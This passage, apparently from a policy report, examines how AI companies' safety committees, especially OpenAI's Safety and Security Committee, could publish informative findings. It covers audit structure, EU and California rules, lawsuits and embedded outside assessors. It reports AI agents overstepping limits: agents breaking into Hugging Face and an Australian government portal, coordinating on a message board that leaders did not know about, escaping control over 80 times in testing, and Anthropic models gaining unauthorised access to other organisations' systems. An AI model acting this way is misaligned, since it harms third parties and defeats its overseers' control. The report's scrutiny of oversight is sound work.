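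When California allowed OpenAI's restructuring, the state Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI's leaders must also meet regularly with the office, so the office's lawyers may know far more about the SSC than the public does. Neither side has published anything about how often they meet or what they discuss.

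Even if a report arrives on time, it might not mention the SSC. The report must show progress on the mission, and OpenAI could fill it with medical research and charitable grants. Not For Private Gain expects the grants to feature prominently because they are the part of the nonprofit's work OpenAI most likes to discuss. The *Report Card* adds that OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, which would make leaving out the SSC easier to defend.

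Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover eight topics, several of which concern the SSC directly. It asks OpenAI for figures on the SSC's funding and staff, so that readers can compare years, and asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. OpenAI needs to settle that last question before the sale, because new shareholders will buy on the basis of whatever rights exist then.

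The group also wants to know how directors handle conflicts of interest, and the *Report Card* gives an example. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. D'Angelo was one of the SSC's four members in 2024. Buying chips is not obviously a safety decision, and D'Angelo may have stepped aside from it, but a sentence in an annual report could clarify whether he did.

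OpenAI faces a similar complaint. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. The allegation is specific enough that OpenAI could answer it by pointing to the documents. If they exist only inside the company, the SSC may be reading assessments that the public should also have.

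### Anthropic's admissions and risk reports

Anthropic sets a better example of admitting mistakes. When it announced a revised Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it acknowledged that it had not met every requirement of the old policy in the first year. Staff had finished one set of tests three days late. The company had also been unclear about where to record changes to some provisional tests. In other tests, it had skipped standard techniques that might have drawn slightly better performance from the model.

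These failures were small, and Anthropic itself judged that they had posed minimal risk. But in each admission, Anthropic compared what its staff did with what its policy required, which OpenAI never did in its 2024 update. A cynic would point out that a company can easily look honest by admitting to a three-day delay, but the admission about techniques is less trivial than it sounds, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's best work can miss a dangerous ability.

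In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Outsiders could therefore see which rule was in question and that the company had responded to its uncertainty by applying the stricter protections.

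Later that year Anthropic went further and published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or pursue harmful aims of their own, along with two reviews of the report. One was by METR, which agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. The other was by an internal team whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety case. This is a rare example of an AI company publishing its own reviewers' views, including their criticisms.

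Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic is to publish a risk report every three to six months. Such reports are useful because they give outsiders something to examine. METR could criticise the weak survey in the February report only because Anthropic had described it. Outsiders can't assess the SSC's two requests for delay in this way, because the reasoning behind them hasn't been published.

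In July 2026, Anthropic also published an investigation of three incidents in its cyberattack tests. *Not For Private Gain* notes that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left the models in an environment that was not sealed off.

Readers learn far more from all this about the company's evidence than about its overseers. Anthropic itself made the 2024 admissions, and neither its board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust published a separate view on whether its list of failures was complete. If a director had thought one of the failures serious, outsiders would not have learned it from the announcement.

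### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers mostly publish test results and descriptions of their procedures. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed that the model had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, which set off the company's review process. The card did not include the response plan or describe any discussion of it by an internal council.

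Microsoft's Responsible AI Transparency Report for 2024 stated that the team handling sensitive uses of AI had received more than 900 cases since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. These cases cover far more than frontier models, but the numbers at least show that people use the process. The number of projects that the team stopped or changed would be more revealing. If reviewers approved all 300 cases in a year, the product teams might be very careful, or the review might be lenient.

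Meta's 2025 framework explains how senior decision-makers should weigh a risk assessment, but not how they have weighed any particular one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish the model card until August, so early users did not have the company's account of its tests. Neither company regularly publishes a report by an internal reviewer. Since neither describes a standing committee with the SSC's powers, there may be nobody with both the responsibility and the independence to write one.

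### The DeepMind Health reviewers

An earlier panel shows that company-appointed reviewers can publish criticism under their own names. In 2016 DeepMind, which Google owned, invited a group of public figures to scrutinise its health business. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the group. The members were unpaid outsiders, so this was not an internal committee in the usual sense, but DeepMind chose them and paid for their investigations.

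DeepMind Health's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. To test it, the Royal Free hospital trust in London had given the company access to the records of about 1.6 million patients. The reviewers looked at how DeepMind handled patient data, what its contracts allowed and how it dealt with patients and the public. They also hired a security firm to look for weaknesses in DeepMind's systems.

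Their first annual report appeared in July 2017. The security firm had found only minor problems, but the reviewers criticised DeepMind for failing to engage with patients early on and for a lack of clarity in its original agreement with the Royal Free. That week the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, went further and ruled that the trust had broken the law in how it shared the records. The reviewers, whom DeepMind had appointed, could embarrass the company, but only the regulator could make a legal finding and require changes.

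The second report, in June 2018, raised subjects that managers probably found more awkward than data security. The reviewers asked DeepMind to explain how its health business would make money and how independent it was of Google, its owner. They also warned that DeepMind could gain excessive monopoly power if hospitals came to depend on its systems.

The panel had no power to stop a product, so its influence depended on publishing. The SSC can hold up a release worth billions of dollars, but its members have not published a report explaining when they think it should do so.

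The panel published two reports, but that did not keep it going either. In November 2018, five months after the warning about Google, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division. The company said the panel had suited a British business but was unlikely to be the right structure for a global one.

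## What must a report contain to be informative?

A report on a safety review is informative if a reader could learn from it that something was wrong and later check whether the company had fixed it. OpenAI's September 2024 update meets neither condition, because it contained no findings or deadlines. Anthropic's admission that staff had finished one set of tests three days late concerned a small matter, but it meets the first condition because it identifies a rule and a breach of it.

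A report of no problems can still be informative if it shows that the reviewers looked in the right places and would have reported any problems they found. It therefore needs to describe its methods more fully than a critical report does.

### The contents, and the reason for each

| Contents | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | Whether silence about a subject means that reviewers found no problem or that they never looked |
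| Period covered | Whether staff followed a rule for six months or on one day |
| Access obtained | Whether reviewers saw the records or only heard managers describe them |
| Methods | How likely the reviewers were to catch a failure |
| Standard applied | Whether the company broke a rule or could merely do better |
| Findings by severity | Which problems could lead to serious harm |
| Causes | Whether the planned fix will stop the problem from coming back |
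| Recommendations | What the reviewers wanted, as opposed to what managers accepted |
| Management response | Who has to act, and by what date |
| Disagreements | Whether the conclusion was a close call |
| Remaining uncertainty | What the reviewers still do not know |
| Status of earlier findings | Whether the company did what it promised last time |

Companies have little reason to volunteer what their committees do not review, but these exclusions can be very revealing. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had stated in a 2025 report that it did not review research models the company never meant to release, somebody might have asked who did review them, a year before agents running mostly on such a model broke into Hugging Face.

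Reviewers could describe their access using the scheme in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the information auditors might use into four kinds: structural (such as policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and the designs of controls), operational (interviews, incident records and internal test results) and technical (logs, code and model evaluations). A reviewer who has seen only structural information can say that a rule exists, but not that anyone follows it.

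The methods section should include numbers, such as how many releases the reviewers checked. Reviewers should also define their severity scale before they write the findings, because managers are likely to argue hardest about the severity ratings.

A committee can report a disagreement without naming anyone. If it writes that "one of the five members would have delayed the release," readers learn that the decision was not obvious, and no member faces much pressure.

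Readers need the status of earlier findings to apply the second half of the test. Each finding needs a number that stays the same across reports, so that readers can notice if an awkward one disappears. A committee's second report is a better basis for judging it than the first, which has no earlier findings to follow up.

Finally, the reviewers should write the report, and the managers' replies should appear separately under the managers' names. Otherwise readers can't be sure whose view they are reading, which is a problem in parts of OpenAI's update.

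### How auditors build a finding

Internal auditors normally build a finding from five parts. The criteria are what should have happened, the condition is what did happen, and the cause explains the gap between the two. The effect is the harm that resulted or could have resulted, and the recommendation is what to do about it. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) also require auditors to report who will deal with each finding and by what date, and later to confirm that those people did so.

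OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is fairly clear about the condition (leaders did not know about the agents' message board) and the effect (they let the tests resume without taking it into account). But it lacks a standard, because OpenAI has published no rule on who should have told the leaders, or when. OpenAI has also barely explained the cause.

Without a standard, managers can reply that nobody broke a rule, and they may be right. In that case, the finding is that the company needed a rule, which is a criticism of whoever wrote the procedures rather than the staff on duty.

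If a report doesn't identify the cause of a problem, the company may fix only the symptom, as OpenAI did with its patches in early July. To find a useful cause, auditors generally keep asking why until they reach something managers can change. "An engineer forgot to pass on the message" is rarely a good place to stop, because auditors can still ask why the message depended on one engineer's memory.

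### One phrase from 2024, rewritten

OpenAI wrote in its 2024 update that it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", which means dividing information so that each employee can see less of it. The table shows how a reviewer might have written this as a complete finding. **Every detail in the table is invented**, including the rule, the figures and the dispute, and there is no evidence that OpenAI had this problem.

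| Part | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Number and severity | Finding 3, high. "High" means that an intruder could use the weakness to learn how to copy or steal an unreleased model. |
| Scope and date | Employee accounts that could open the main store of documents on unreleased models, as they stood on 15 July 2024. Reviewers did not examine contractors' accounts. |
| Access and method | Reviewers had the full list of 400 accounts. They drew 60 at random and compared them with staff records. |
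| Standard | Under company rules, employees lose access within two working days of leaving a project. |
| Condition | Of the 60 accounts, 21 belonged to people who had left the project earlier than that. |
| Cause | Access ended only when the employee's former manager asked for it to end, and nobody checked whether managers had asked. |
| Effect | An intruder who took over one of these accounts could have read the documents. Reviewers found no sign that anyone had. |
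| Recommendation | Connect staff records to the access system, so that access ends automatically. |
| Management response | Accepted. The head of security will remove the outdated access by 30 September and automate the process by 31 December 2024. |
| Disagreement | Managers wanted to rate the finding medium, because the store did not contain model weights. The committee kept it at high. |
| Remaining uncertainty | Access logs go back only 90 days, so reviewers cannot rule out earlier misuse. |
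| Follow-up | Reviewers will check a new random sample of 60 accounts in March 2025 and publish the result in April. |

A reader can estimate from this that about 140 of the 400 accounts broke the rule, because 35% of the sample did. Allowing for sampling error, the true number was probably between 100 and 190, which is far too many to blame on a few careless managers.

The reader can also judge the follow-up. If the second sample of 60 contained no outdated accounts, the repair would have worked well, because even if only 5% of all accounts were still outdated, the chance of drawing none of them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If 15 of the 60 were still outdated, the apparent drop from 35% to 25% could easily be due to chance, and the committee should not close the finding.

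OpenAI's actual wording allows neither calculation.

Another benefit of the format is that reviewers can't fill it in without doing the work. A committee that had only watched a presentation about access controls would have nothing to put under method or condition.

### What Europe and California require

Two sets of rules now require large developers to write down some of this. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out ways for companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show that they comply with the Act some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

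In California, the main law is SB 53, in force since January 2026. All the duties in the table except incident reporting come from section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code.

| Subject | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees safety | The company's framework describes who is responsible for what | The company's public framework describes its internal governance |
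| Breaches of the company's own rules | The company assesses them at least every 12 months, with reasons, and plans a remedy if they could recur | No list, but the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance |
| Decision to release a model | The company gives the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and explains how it reached the decision | The company publishes summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results |
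| Use inside the company | The company tells the AI Office how it uses the model | The company sends the state summaries of its risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Serious incidents | The company reports them to the AI Office and analyses the root cause | The company describes how it responds to incidents, and reports them |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where these are necessary to assess or reduce risks | The framework and a report on each new model, with reasons for any redactions |

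The EU code's yearly assessment comes closest to a proper audit finding. A company has to identify each time it did not follow its own framework, give the reasons and plan a remedy where needed, so the assessment includes a standard, a condition, a cause and a response. But the company can assess itself and doesn't have to publish the result. The code does not expressly require it to send the assessment to the AI Office, although the office can ask for evidence that the company has followed the code.

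The AI Office receives a Model Report for each model, which must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office can ask for more. European officials are therefore entitled to raw test material that, as far as the public knows, the SSC's directors do not routinely see. The Model Report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold. A committee could usefully copy this requirement, because readers would then know in advance when to stop relying on a conclusion.

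European officials may also know more about the causes of incidents. A company that follows the code must make a first report within five days of learning of its model's role in a serious cybersecurity breach. It must submit a root cause analysis within 60 days after resolving the incident. If OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a serious incident under the code, the AI Office could have an explanation for the failures of June and July that the public lacks.

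California law gives ordinary readers more information, because a company must publish its framework and its reports on new models whether or not anyone thinks publication is necessary. The law's ban on misleading statements could also cover what a company says about its review committee. If a company announced that its committee had checked its compliance with the framework and found no breaches, that statement would have to be substantially true, or at least reasonable and made in good faith. A company can avoid the risk of violating the ban in this way by saying nothing about the committee.

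Some of these duties concern internal review directly. Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the governance practices that ensure staff follow the framework. The EU code is more specific about roles. Under the code, a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how serious risks are managed, and an internal audit function or its equivalent checks this work for the board.

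Under the code, the executive who monitors those risks should not also run research or product development. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese is vice-president of both research and safety. If Glaese holds the monitoring role, OpenAI would have to show in some other way that its arrangement is adequate.

Neither set of rules requires anyone to publish what a committee asked for, what it objected to or how its members voted. Under the EU code, companies keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments to show the AI Office on request. The SSC's two formal requests to delay a model would presumably belong in that record, so the AI Office could ask about them even though the public cannot.

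AB 1405, a newer Californian law, comes closest to listing what a good report contains. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditor who checks whether an AI company's controls comply with state law will have to report the audit's scope and limits, the results with supporting documents, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Mondaq's list does not include causes, disagreements or the status of earlier findings, and companies do not have to commission these audits. An internal committee could still use the same headings.

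On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that companies in its AI accord would aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the talks. The announcement, as CNA reported it, does not commit them to publishing the reviews. If all six committees published reviews against the same text, readers could compare the companies far more easily than they can using six unrelated frameworks.

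### Eight questions for OpenAI's annual report

OpenAI's restructuring agreements already require it to publish an annual report, and Not For Private Gain has proposed eight topics for it. Four of them are mainly about the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The group asks about four things. The first is the scope of the committee's rights, meaning which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions and need its approval. The second is how the committee has used those rights, which would include its requests for delay and any part it played in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. The third is the committee's funding, staff and access to OpenAI's own technology, and whether the recent incidents have led the company to provide more. The fourth is how OpenAI told the committee about incidents as they came to light, and what the committee then did.

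The group's other questions are more general. It asks how directors who sit on both boards handle their divided loyalties, including whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers, and how the company's board decides which directors are independent. It also asks whether the nonprofit's powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a sale of shares to the public. Finally, it asks what OpenAI has done to prepare for its charter commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival comes close to building AGI first.

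These are good questions, and OpenAI could answer most of them in a page or two. But they mostly cover the committee's powers and conduct, with much less on what it has found wrong at OpenAI. The company could truthfully report that the SSC had four staff, met 12 times and heard about every incident within a day, and readers would still not know of a single weakness in OpenAI's procedures. The list should include the committee's findings, and the status of each, as a ninth topic. The SSC should write and sign that part of the company's annual report itself, because otherwise managers would be describing their own overseers.

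### When secrecy is justified

Companies object to publishing reports like this mainly because the details could help attackers, reveal trade secrets, or make staff and directors less candid.

A public report can leave out details that would help attackers and still be informative. In the invented finding above, the public version could omit the sentence about the logs, because an intruder could learn from it how long to wait before evidence disappeared. It might still say that, in a sample check in July 2024, about a third of accounts could open confidential research files after the account holders had changed projects, contrary to company rules. It would also say that reviewers rated the problem high, that the head of security had to fix it by 31 December, and that the result of a second check would appear in April. Readers would then know what was wrong and when to look for proof of the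 repair.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information, because a fact such as a missed deadline is not a trade secret, though a training method may well be. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model from audits of governance, which cover board oversight, escalation of problems and the power to override a decision, among other things. They expect governance audits to need little specialised technical work. They also expect the conclusions to stay valid for longer, because a company changes its decision-making less often than its models. So the findings that readers most need from a committee like the SSC would probably reveal few technical secrets.

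Candour is harder to protect, because employees may tell a director less if they think their words will appear in public. Three safety researchers at OpenAI lost their jobs in October 2026, and some of their former colleagues may already be wary. A report should therefore rely on records where it can and never make it easy to guess who said what. Sometimes this will be impossible because only two people knew about a problem, and the committee may then have to keep the evidence private and publish only the remedy.

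OpenAI has already accepted a compromise between disclosure and confidentiality with outsiders. Apollo Research, one of its four embedded assessors, is to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. According to thezvi, each will set out its methods, conclusions and limits, including the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects readers' ability to judge the conclusion.

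The terms on staff interviews are stricter. Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This should keep rumours out of the findings, but it also lets the company block a fact that only its employees know. The main protection against this is that Apollo can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. If outsiders can publish unfavourable findings even under these imperfect terms, it is hard to see why OpenAI's own directors could not.

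#### A full version for regulators

A company could give regulators the complete report and publish a shorter one, so that someone outside the company could check whether the public version was fair. The EU code already works roughly this way for Model Reports, which the AI Office receives without redactions except where national security law requires them.

California's experience suggests that such an arrangement should not depend on a company's goodwill. In its November 2026 lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about the Hugging Face attack with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and no court has tested the allegation. Either way, a regulator would do better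 to receive every committee report on a fixed date than to have to start asking after an incident.

#### Marked redactions

Under SB 53, a company that removes information from a required document must keep the original for five years and describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. This is a large improvement on an ordinary company announcement, where readers cannot tell whether anything is missing.

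However, the rule covers only documents the law requires, and a committee's report is not one of them. A company could also leave a subject out from the start, leaving nothing to redact. A fixed list of contents makes such omissions harder. If every report has a heading for disagreements, the company has to write "none", describe them, or explain why it has withheld them.

#### Delayed release

A delay gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. The delay needs a fixed end, though, because if publication waits for the repair, a company can avoid publishing by never making it. Security researchers have long given companies a set period, often 90 days, before disclosing a flaw. Similarly, under the EU code, a company cannot delay publication of outside evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

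Delaying disclosure is less suitable for a finding about an upcoming launch. If a committee has serious doubts about a model, telling users six months after release does little to help those who have already been using it.

#### Counts without technical detail

Reporting numbers can avoid most of the problems with secrecy, and California will soon publish some. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the state must begin issuing yearly anonymised reports on critical safety incidents and yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports by 1 January 2027.

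But counts are easy to misread. Zico Kolter testified that the SSC had formally requested two delays, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether the committee had reviewed four models or 40. The count also leaves out the informal delays. If outsiders judged the committee by its formal requests alone, directors and managers could keep the number low by settling everything informally.

It would be more informative to report how many findings the committee opened and closed in a year, and how many were overdue, at each level of severity. Suppose a committee reported nine severe findings still open at the end of 2027, and seven of the same nine still open a year later. Readers would know that the company had left most of these problems unfixed for a year, even without knowing what they were, and could ask its directors why they had accepted that.

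## What evidence can outsiders get that the company did not choose to publish?

The best public evidence of how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses its powers comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Courts can make directors answer questions under oath, and state attorneys general can demand documents. Some outside researchers now work inside AI companies, and employees sometimes disclose information. These sources have provided useful but partial information about safety review, but as far as is known, the public has not seen the SSC's minutes or any of its written requests.

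### Sworn testimony

On 12 May 2026, Zico Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Kolter described the SSC's two requests for delay, saying the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain.

Lying under oath is a crime, so this testimony is stronger evidence than a press interview, but it is ambiguous. "Sort of formally" could describe a recorded vote, which leaves a document that an attorney general can ask for, or a firm phone call, which may leave no record. The lack of pushback that Kolter reported may mean that managers respect the committee, or that its members asked only for delays that did the company little harm. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how long each delay lasted and which launch date it disrupted.

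Nobody at the trial had much reason to ask about internal safety review. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Lawyers question witnesses to win a case, so facts about internal review tend to come out only when they help one side.

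Kolter also confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. The committee therefore probably made at least one of its two requests, and perhaps both, when the nonprofit had no full-time staff.

Other witnesses described earlier failures. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition about a new model that was due to go before an internal safety board. She said Sam Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

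Murati's account resembles Helen Toner's account of Altman telling directors about safety approvals that did not exist. The two accounts make each other more believable, although neither witness is neutral, since Toner helped dismiss Altman and Murati now runs a competing company. Courthouse News reported similar video testimony from Tasha McCauley, another former director, who said the board had lacked a "high degree of confidence" that it was well informed.

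The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not show whether Murati or McCauley was right, because the jury decided other questions. Their testimony is also little evidence about the SSC today, because McCauley left the board in 2023 and Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, the month the committee became independent.

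### What the attorneys general can demand

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can ask OpenAI about the SSC without suing, because the restructuring agreements require the company's leaders to meet with them regularly. Not For Private Gain points out that the agreements also let an attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. California could presumably use this to have an experienced auditor read the committee's records, but it has not announced doing so.

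California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its own published safety framework. That sum is tiny for OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, but a penalty case would put a specific breach on the public record.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, but that document leaves out some of the promises in its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain lists several, including the promise to stop developing a model at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's job of judging whether safeguards are sufficient. If executives launched a model without consulting that group, OpenAI might break the Preparedness Framework without breaking the one that SB 53 enforces with fines. It would still have to avoid misleading the public about what it had done.

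#### California's lawsuit

California sued on 16 November 2026 under broader laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. A review committee exists largely to catch that kind of conduct. But the state makes its allegations "on information and belief", the usual legal wording for claims a party believes but has not yet proved, and says OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knows about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also reports the state's claim that detailed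 questions went unanswered. The attorney general is therefore accusing OpenAI of breaking its internal rules without having seen much of the internal record.

The strongest item in the complaint is OpenAI's own admission, according to the state, that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. But OpenAI had not published the total, and outsiders can now ask the SSC how many of these cases it heard about and when.

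OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied stonewalling and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The state responds by citing a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

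These positions are mostly compatible. A company can give many briefings and still withhold documents, and the Australian intrusion can be serious without matching the Hugging Face attack. The dispute over documents matters most for internal review, because in a briefing the company chooses what to describe, just as its managers choose what to tell the SSC.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, but a different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state also asks the court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

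The greater value for outsiders may lie in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Because the Foundation is a defendant, the state could ask for the SSC's minutes and the briefings the committee received in the first week of July. Those papers should show whether anyone told the committee about the compromised server before the tests resumed.

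The public might never see these documents, because companies often persuade courts to keep commercial documents confidential. Myrow notes that a settlement before trial would also limit what comes out. A settlement could still help if it required OpenAI to publish an account of its internal oversight. Otherwise, California might learn about that oversight but be unable to share what it found.

#### Other authorities

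Other states have started their own inquiries. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that want answers about the attack, and Myrow reports that 15 states besides California have told OpenAI to preserve its records. That is a modest but useful step, because investigators can't later recover chat messages the company has deleted. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has opened an industry-wide investigation, which may take years.

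The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena with 16 requests and defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and board members, so the state could argue that the subpoena covers the SSC's documents. None of these inquiries has yet produced a public finding about the committee.

### Researchers inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies accept embedded assessors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give assessors "employee-like access". Anthropic announced an arrangement with the evaluator METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November.

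The companies had to give up some control over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable power over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

The table compares the terms. "Unclear" means that published accounts do not settle the point.

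| Arrangement | Access | Length | Publication | Talking to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Unclear | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Data and code for agreed claims, models and periods | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential details to come out | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; strict limits on publishing what they say |
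| METR at OpenAI | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Unclear | METR can publish, subject to confidentiality | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests, and safety case documents | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
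| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems | Unclear | Some lessons, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Unclear |

#### Who can talk to whom

Anthropic's terms are much better suited to finding out whether internal review works. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's incidents and practices as well as its models. If METR staff heard over lunch that a team had skipped a required review, they could look into it and publish what they found, subject to the redaction rules. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

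The same tip would be harder for Apollo to use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An engineer with a complaint about a senior manager would have good reason to keep quiet. Even after an approved conversation, the limits on publishing what employees say would apply.

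Anthropic guards against leaks differently, by binding the METR team to confidentiality agreements. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR staff on other projects, even other Anthropic projects, cannot see the team's work. This protects secrets without Anthropic deciding in advance which employees the assessors may hear from.

Anthropic's arrangement still has gaps. The company chose its own reviewer, and the exclusion for legally privileged material could matter a great deal. If a lawyer advises the board on whether a launch would break the company's safety policy, Anthropic could withhold that advice, and the discussion around it might be the best record of how the directors decided. Anthropic also gives its less trusted evaluators far weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report,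 needs the company's approval to publish.

#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of "employee-like access", and on any ordinary reading of the phrase they are right. Employees can use Slack and can talk to colleagues without needing approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to speak to employees. Von Arx argues for open conversations because staff "help you find your blind spots".

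Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but published terms support most of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project was narrower than METR had proposed.

In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, recalls watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised the access, and nobody had a good answer.

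OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees. It presents the agreements as the first phase of the programme and as part of its commitments under the White House's AI accord. Thezvi notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Four months with a list of approved contacts does not fulfil that pledge, though OpenAI may still do so in a later phase.

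#### What earlier outside reviews could show

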